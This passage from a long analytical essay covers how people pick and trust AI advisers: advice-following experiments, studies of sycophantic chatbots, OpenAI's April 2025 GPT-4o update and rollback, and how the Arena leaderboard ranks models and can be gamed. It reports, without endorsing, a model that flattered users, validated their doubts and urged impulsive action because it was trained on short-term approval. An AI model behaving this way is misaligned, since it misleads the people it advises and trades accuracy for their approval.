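People who were unsure to begin with usually followed the adviser, whatever its record. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the last question, and the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. Among 123 students who got feedback, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among 128 students without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance,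 so even an adviser that students knew had been wrong four times in a row had some influence.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants learned something without feedback. The agreement formula explains much of the difference. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong, which makes *p* equal to one half. An adviser that is always right and one that is always wrong then each agree with the participant on two of the four, so agreement carried no information about an adviser's accuracy.

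The researchers arranged this on purpose, but picking questions at random wouldn't have helped much, because students got only about 49% of the 30 questions right. Going by confidence would have helped little more, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject they don't understand may be in much the same position. Someone who knows the subject fairly well is more like the participants in the dots task, and has a better chance of noticing which adviser is good.

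The students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But resisting a false claim did not make them more suspicious of the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

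People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation. Their reliance rose little when the adviser had a good record, and fell mainly when feedback exposed its mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar pattern with statistical forecasts, where people were willing to use the model until they saw it make mistakes.

### What the conversations leave open about choice

Jones and colleagues gave each participant one adviser, with no option to swap it for another, and measured reliance. The experiments therefore do not show which adviser people would have picked, and people might have picked better than their reliance suggests. In the second experiment, students without feedback followed all three kinds of adviser equally, but in a survey afterwards, those with the always-right adviser said it had been wrong less often than the other students said theirs had. Given a choice,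 students could have acted on that impression. In the third experiment, however, students' estimates of how often their adviser had been wrong matched its record only if they had received feedback.

The setting was also unusual. The first three experiments used students at a single American university, who had five short conversations in one session and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The questions were hard puzzles that few people have strong feelings about. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer is usually mistaken. Its mistakes may be more or less convincing than a lie.

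Without feedback, the students failed to tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong. This is troubling because the products people are likely to choose between are all far better than an adviser that is always wrong, and they often differ by only a few points. With feedback, participants in the fourth experiment relied much more on an adviser that was always right than on one that was right half the time (90% against 55%). This fits the earlier calculation, in which a short trial is enough to identify a very bad adviser but not to separate two good ones.

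### AI advisers compared with human ones

The participants in the fourth experiment were 386 American adults recruited online, some of whom served as advisers. Everyone who was deciding got feedback. Across all questions, people in the end sided with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, had the advantage from the first question, before anyone had seen an adviser's track record.

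This does not show that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor, because the human advisers were other participants who knew no more than the people they advised. They had to defend an answer that the researchers had assigned at random, and about half the time they had rejected that answer themselves. The AI's messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics. A good record helped the AI but made little difference for the humans (51% for those who had always been right against 45% for those right half the time). Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers' weak explanations may have offset the benefit of having been right.

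In a later study, people trusted an AI adviser more than a human one but did not act differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, people chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. The final sample of 572 included those who acted as advisers. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed this. The findings on trust and donations were the same when the researchers left out those who did not believe they had chatted with a person.

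People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and its advice as more convincing. The AI also affirmed what they wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans, so the donations don't show which adviser people would have followed if the two had disagreed. The ratings also don't show that people recognised better advice, because there is no correct amount to give. People liked the AI's advice more, but Maier and colleagues assigned the advisers instead of letting people choose.

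### Advisers that share a person's values

Many personal questions have no correct answer, so feedback cannot show which adviser is more accurate. People may reasonably want an adviser that cares about the same things they do, which can mean one that shares their reasons or one that reaches their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreement on reasons from agreement on conclusions.

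They gave 121 people in the US and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. Each dilemma set two values against each other. For each person, the researchers counted the option that matched the higher-scored value as the favoured decision.

Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma. For someone who values friendship above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care for the friend, and another recommended going because it would be good for the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over the long run also means not overextending oneself. Participants then said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma of their own.

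Participants picked the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31%, and the one that matched only the decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate an alternative to their favoured decision if it rests on values they hold. That would be a welcome contrast to the preference for agreement in the dots and dates experiments.

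The results would look the same if people had ignored the reasons and looked only at the decision. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and they split 60% of the choices about evenly, as they would have if the reasons made no difference. The other 40% may have come from people who preferred the other option, since a general questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what someone would do about a particular party. A fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and the other reasons, would have helped to separate the explanations. The researchers had written such replies but did not show them.

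The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would say. Among those who picked an adviser, none of the three was clearly preferred. Participants could now also refuse all three, and they did so more often as the AI's role grew. They refused in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them to check, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. The choices about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, which included apologising to someone and screening job candidates, so harder tasks don't explain the increase from 12% to 38%. All of the tasks were hypothetical, and people might delegate more or less in real situations.

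## GPT-4o: when users prefer the adviser that agrees with them

In laboratory experiments, people who never find out the right answers tend to prefer an adviser that agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that agreed with people far too readily, partly because users who tried it before release had liked it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

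OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, the default model for most people, on 24 and 25 April. The only hint in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* was a line about "subtle changes" in how the model responds. A week later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

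### How users' approval got the update released

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

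People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, when they know whether they liked it but often not whether it was right. Training on these ratings rewards a model for pleasing people as well as for being right. OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The standard automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

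By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

The testers were right, although testers probably have similar vague doubts before many launches that turn out fine. The A/B test is also weaker evidence about flattery than it seems, because OpenAI's account gives no figures from it and the update made other changes, including to memory and technical problem-solving. Users may have liked those changes and put up with the flattery.

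### Few people used the menu

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed at least eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Until then, users who wanted a better answer to a hard question could pick a reasoning model from a menu. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step and takes longer to answer. With GPT-5, software chose between a quick answer and a reasoned one based on the question. Paying users kept a short menu and could still ask for reasoning.

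Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures that Willison (2025) quoted as a sign of how little people had used the old menu. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, had risen from 7% to 24%.

Plus subscribers were paying for access to better models, yet on a typical day 93% of them did not use a reasoning model. Some had no hard questions that day, and someone who used a reasoning model once a week would be counted on only one day in seven. Automatic selection does not explain the entire rise, since many people probably tried GPT-5's reasoning out of curiosity in its first days, and Plus subscribers could still select it by hand. But use more than tripled within three days among people who had always been free to choose reasoning, which is good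 evidence that many of them had been using the default rather than choosing a model.

OpenAI has since reversed its move to automatic selection. In December 2025, it stopped switching users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models, and said that this would "maximize choice". The company told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. They may well have preferred faster answers, but OpenAI also had a financial reason to reach that conclusion, because reasoning costs it more. In September 2026, it also ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and for Pro, its most expensive plan. Anyone who wants more reasoning must now ask for it, and most people won't if they behave as they did before August 2025.

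Even people who choose a setting may not get what they chose. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default reasoning time because users liked faster responses, and mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting too. Subscribers who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks.

The quality of the default model matters a great deal to people who never choose a model themselves. OpenAI tested two of its 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about finance, medicine and law. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, compared with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, the number of responses with at least one factual error fell by about 62% with Luna and 68% with Sol. On those figures, someone who stayed with the old model would get more than two and a half times as many faulty answers as someone using Luna, while Luna would produce only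 about a fifth more than Sol, so getting the update would matter far more than picking the better of the two new models.

### The protest and the return of GPT-4o

Some users strongly preferred GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just removed from ChatGPT. Its loss was the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), a software developer's account written the day after GPT-5 launched. One user there relied on the model for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay. Others had treated the old models as therapists and friends, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025).

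Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was in every paying user's menu. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Users had reasons to protest that had nothing to do with flattery. OpenAI had taken away a tool they used every day, without notice. GPT-5 was also sometimes worse than it should have been. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that Altman blamed the automatic switcher. And OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before, so the protesters were not asking for the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

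Users often said they missed GPT-4o's warmth, which is different from agreement. A warm friend can still tell you that you are wrong. But warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in language models. An earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the first experiment below found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share among paying users must have been higher, since only they could choose it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also doesn't show that everyone else had compared the models and preferred the new one. GPT-4o was the most used model when it was the default, and very few users chose it afterwards,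 which is stronger evidence of the effect of defaults than of what users thought of GPT-4o.

### A choice between three chatbots

Better evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic advice requires varying the sycophancy while keeping the rest of the product the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the last of their five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each then discussed it briefly with three chatbots, called Model A, B and C, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

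All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to agree with users and support their reasoning, and another to challenge users and point out flaws. The third was neutral. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without instructions, the researchers ran the neutral chatbot's answers through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The test statistic in the paper implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. The order in which people tried the chatbots made no difference.

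People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were about as likely as everyone else to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Usefulness therefore does not explain why the sycophantic chatbot was so popular, though it would be wrong to say that people knowingly gave up useful advice for comfort. In another study, 391 people rated a single conversation, and the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support but not on practical advice or new perspectives.

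The preference lasted throughout the longest study, in which researchers divided 1,364 people between the three chatbots and a group with none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more helpful and more understanding than people with the other two rated theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. They were also more willing to act on its advice, which matters because the researchers had picked topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

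The sycophantic chatbot had small drawbacks. Its users' satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with others. Its advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of other people. It is harder to say whether the advice was worse for the person asking.

### Thirty decisions with an agreeable chatbot

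Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger, and splitting savings between a safe account and the stock market. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots.

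The ordinary chatbot imitated ChatGPT and was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first leaning. The other chatbot had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the figure to 77%.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and fewer wanted it again. The last result is the closest to a choice of adviser, but it is also the weakest, significant only at the 10% level.

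The ordinary chatbot's agreeableness did less harm than most experts expected. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how much people's decisions typically vary). A chat with the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, so on average it moved people away from their first leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann, who ran the survey, think the gap narrowed because even an agreeable chatbot mentions things people have overlooked. The chatbot raised some points against the user's leaning, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

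The more sycophantic chatbot did not measurably narrow the gap. It improved accuracy less than the ordinary chatbot did, although the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more confident in their decisions. Their confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which chatbot was better. Their ratings of usefulness were a better guide, because they rated the ordinary chatbot as more useful and it seems to have helped them more.

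### Why the two experiments may both be right

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the results.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What people asked about | A situation in their own life | Set decisions, most with money at stake |
| What the sycophantic chatbot competed with | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | A chatbot about as agreeable as ChatGPT |
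| What people chose | Which one to continue talking to | Same or different chatbot for a future conversation |
| Result | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one | Fewer wanted the more sycophantic one again |

The wording of the choice probably matters least. Asking people which chatbot they want to "continue talking to" invites them to pick the most pleasant one, while asking which they want for their next decision invites them to pick the most useful one. But if that difference were the whole explanation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants should still have enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot more, and they enjoyed it less.

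A more promising explanation is that people like some agreement but not too much. This would fit both results, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared a lot of agreement with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fair amount with even more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's products may already be close to the point where more agreement makes people like them less. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model.

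This would also change what the 54.6% means. Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer people an ordinary chatbot, so anyone who wanted the mild encouragement that ChatGPT usually gives could get it only from the sycophantic one. Some of those who picked it might have preferred something in between, and adding an unmodified chatbot to the choice would show how many.

People's preference for a chatbot that agrees with them probably also depends on the subject. Someone worried about a friendship may want to feel understood as well as get advice. Reassurance is little help to someone who needs a tax estimate or whose bonus depends on the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot affected people's choices about as much in moral and subjective decisions as in the other tasks. But those decisions involved small sums and hypothetical policies, not the participants' own lives,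 and a similar effect on choices doesn't mean that people liked the chatbots equally in every task.

OpenAI's A/B test fits the explanation about subject better than the one about the amount of agreement. Like Conlon and Schwardmann, the company compared an already agreeable GPT-4o with a more agreeable one, but its users seemed to like the new version, possibly because many of them were talking about their own lives. OpenAI later said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company published no figures and made several changes in the same update, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

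If people want different amounts of agreement, a company can let them choose. OpenAI promised more control over ChatGPT's behaviour after the April update, added four optional personalities alongside GPT-5, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such options are enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. But those participants were choosing between Models A, B and C, and nobody had told them that one would agree with whatever they said.

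## Arena: a leaderboard built on blind votes

The best-known public ranking of AI models comes from people choosing between chatbots whose names they cannot see. Arena runs a website where anyone can put a question to two models at once and vote for the better answer (Arena, 2026). It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later known as LMArena. By 22 November 2026, its main leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes.

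One person would need years to compare two similar chatbots carefully, so Arena pools many people's judgements. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model gains nothing from a famous brand or from being the default on someone's phone.

### How votes become a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how Arena collects votes. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side from models the site has picked, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the answers, calls it a tie or rejects both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names.

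Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On Arena's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players,

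P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives A 64% of the votes. A gap of 15 points gives A only 52%. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, explain. Only gaps between scores carry information, so a score of 1,500 on its own says nothing about how good a model is.

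According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard now also counts votes from ordinary chats that Arena turns into blind comparisons partway through. Arena found that people in these votes favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had answered earlier in the conversation. It now corrects for both effects.

### The top ten in November 2026

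The table shows the top ten on 22 November. The error margins and vote counts come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary that gave the same scores on 30 November. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column applies the formula to the gap between the leader's score and each other model's score.

| | Model | Score | Votes | Typical cost per task | Leader's expected share against it |
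|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | $0.05 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | $0.03 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | $0.08 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max), from Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | $0.10 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | $0.08 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | $0.14 | 53% |
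| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | $0.07 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | $0.24 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | $0.46 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | $0.06 | 54% |

Voters prefer the first model's answer to the tenth's about 54 times in 100. The order is also uncertain. First and second place are 7 points apart, but the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points, if the scores' margins of error are the usual 95% ones and their errors are independent. The models in fifth to tenth place can't be reliably ranked against each other.

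More votes would help, but only slowly. By the standard formula used earlier for comparing chatbots, it would take about 19,000 head-to-head votes to settle which of two models 7 points apart is better. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each pair usually gets tens to hundreds. Bradley-Terry can also use indirect evidence from votes against other models, which is why the published margins are as narrow as they are.

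The order also changes quickly. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1507 points. By late November, newer models had pushed it down to sixth, and only four of September's top ten were still in the top ten. Its score had hardly changed, at 1504, so someone who already used it had little reason to switch.

A model's price is a poor guide to its rank. Claude Fable 5.1 costs about nine times as much per task as the leader and came ninth. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about one cent per task and came eleventh with 1498 points, close enough to get 46% of the votes against the leader. These are the prices software developers pay. Consumers using a free app may not get the same model or reasoning setting that earned the score.

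### What a vote measures

Arena's voters ask their own questions and pick the answer they prefer, and nobody checks whether that answer is correct. Arena describes the text leaderboard as showing which model is "best at everyday chat", although its home page also calls the site "The Official AI Ranking".

Voters can sometimes tell which answer is correct. A programmer can run the code, and anyone can ask a question they already know the answer to. Seeing two answers side by side also shows voters where the models disagree. Which?, for example, asked a question that included a false figure for the ISA allowance. If only one of two models corrected the figure, a voter would at least know there was something to check. If both accepted it, the voter would probably choose the better-written answer, even though both were wrong.

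The overall score also depends on what voters ask. About a third of the votes fall under Arena's category for software and IT services, so the kinds of questions programmers ask count heavily. A model could improve its answers about drug interactions without gaining a point if few voters ask about them, or if those who do can't tell that the answers are better.

Arena voters do not always prefer the model that is newer and more capable on paper. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from a month before the sycophantic update, ranked 101st. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, ranked 113th with high reasoning and 126th in its chat version. Their scores may differ by only a few points. Still, the voters did not see the models' names, so the users who protested in August 2025 were probably not just attached to a familiar product. Some people seem to like GPT-4o's answers at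 least as much as GPT-5's, whether or not GPT-4o's are as accurate.

The ranking also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for chat but first on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages. The leader on that leaderboard would get about 61% of the votes against the tenth model, compared with 54% for chat. The gap may be wider for web pages because voters can see whether a page works, or because models differ more at building web pages than at conversation. In either case, separate scores for each task would help in choosing a model, provided that someone can judge the answers.

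### Llama 4 and private testing

A company that knows what voters like can tune a model to please them. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models after putting a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena. The version that people could download was different. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the released version and changed its policies.

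Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast quoted by Willison that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down". The released version ranked 260th in November 2026. Any model from early 2025 will have fallen a long way by now, but the original GPT-4o, from May 2024, still ranked higher, at 236th. Someone who had chosen Llama 4 because of the experimental version's score would have got a different and less popular model.

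Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem was wider. Arena let some companies test many versions of a model under false names and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs in battles they collected between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

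If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated even if the versions are equally good, because some get lucky votes. Suppose a company enters ten identical models and their scores are normally distributed around the same true value. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that value. With 27 models, it will be about 2 above.

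Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same image model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. With that much noise, the best of ten copies would gain about 17 points by luck, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. On the chat leaderboard, where a new entry might have a margin of error of 10 points, picking the best of ten would add about 8 points. A difference of 8 points represents only a small improvement in the answers people get, but it is larger than the gap between first and second place in November.

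The gain is larger if the versions differ. Two versions of another image model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the simulation is not much help in judging how large the gain is.

Arena called this account misleading. It said it had designed its policy to stop companies from reporting only their highest score from testing, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. If a model's public score uses only votes cast after the company has picked it, the score leaves out any lucky votes from testing and fairly measures how much people like that version. But the company can still pick the version that voters like most, which may not be the most accurate one.

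Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from Arena than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

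For someone choosing an adviser, this experiment matters more than the count of private versions, because a company can apparently do much better on Arena's kind of question without making its model much better at anything else. ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard, though, and the experiment doesn't show how much any company has gained this way.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the claims. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This would explain some of the difference in how much data companies get, but it also means that companies already ahead get more data to learn from. Several of the critics also have an interest, because they work for Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard. They began their investigation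 after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

### How easily first place changes hands

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. In a dataset of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two. They looked for the few votes that most affected the ranking, removed them and recalculated it.

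The result means little more than that the top two models were nearly tied, so nobody should choose the first over the second because of its rank. It doesn't show that a handful of votes could lift a poor model to the top. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were harder to change, which Huang and colleagues think is likely because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions.

When scores are close, companies can also benefit from openly entering near-copies of a model. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket, since it collects its own votes and may score higher by chance. They propose asking each company to first rank its own models against each other. If the votes put some of them in a different order, those models all get the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy gains almost nothing.

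People could also manipulate the rankings on purpose. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated several ways to do this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Single methods raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised them by up to 45. The largest gains took thousands of votes, up to about a tenth of the dataset, while moving up two or three places took less than 2%. Arena now has about 90 times as many votes, which makes large jumps harder, but a new model has only a few thousand votes and may need just a few points to overtake the next one. The simulations show that such rankings are vulnerable, but they are not evidence that anyone has rigged the current one.

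### Voters have become harder to please

Arena's rankings have held up better over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the better model's share showed no trend in 2024.

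The models were the same, so either the voters or their questions must have changed. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after allowing for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers had been. This is probably because people judge an answer against the best AI they have come across, and that standard keeps rising.

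A friend's report that a chatbot "has got worse" is therefore weak evidence against it, though companies do sometimes change a model without changing its name. Arena's scores avoid this problem because they depend on which of two answers people prefer. But they don't show how often neither answer is good enough, so a model can top the leaderboard and still regularly disappoint the people who vote for it. Voters chose "both are bad" in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023, even though the models had improved. A model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month.

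### Who pays for the ranking

Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the rate in December 2025, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (Constantin, 2026). The money comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

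Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. One of the eight computer scientists interviewed in *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) raised conflicts of interest as a concern about how leaderboards are run. Arena has a reason to keep large customers happy, but it also has a reason to be fair, because its data would be worth much less if people stopped believing the ranking. This service can't have caused the favouritism that Singh and colleagues alleged, because it did not exist at the time. Rules that let outsiders check how Arena treats its customers' models would reassure me more.

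### Computer scientists ask their colleagues

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, who should be among the people most likely to use a leaderboard. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, including lab colleagues and experts they followed online, and one said 90% of their use came from recommendations. The group consisted of five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and participants' contacts.

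The paper's main claim is that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them to narrow down their options, yet it counts only six who expressed this kind of scepticism and three who described using a leaderboard as a filter. The lower figure is easier to believe, since people who have barely heard of leaderboards can't have been relying on them. For those who do know them, using a ranking to draw up a shortlist is sensible, because a gap of 100 points is informative even if a gap of 7 is not.

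All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because companies can train a model to do well on a fixed test. Several also found votes easier to understand than test scores. Seven wanted to see costs, which Arena now shows. Other requests included margins of error, separate scores for different tasks, and information about who votes.

Eight people from one network are far too few to show how common any of this is, but the interviews give some idea of how useful a colleague's recommendation is. One researcher's group tried every candidate on a set of examples with known answers and used whichever did best. A recommendation from that group is good evidence for anyone with a similar task. Another researcher had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab, so a newcomer would mostly learn what was popular from that person's recommendation.

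It also matters whether colleagues made up their minds separately. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and a colleague checks twenty answers from each, recommends the one that did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. The colleague will recommend the better model about 68% of the time. If three colleagues do this independently, the majority will be right about 76% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the majority will still be right only about 68% of the time.

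Some participants waited to see what others used before trying a new model. This spares them from testing every release, but if most people in a lab do the same, the lab may choose its favourite model based on very few tests. Participants also tended to keep a model for later projects once they found it good enough, so an early recommendation can affect which model they use for a long time.

### Whether rankings change what people use

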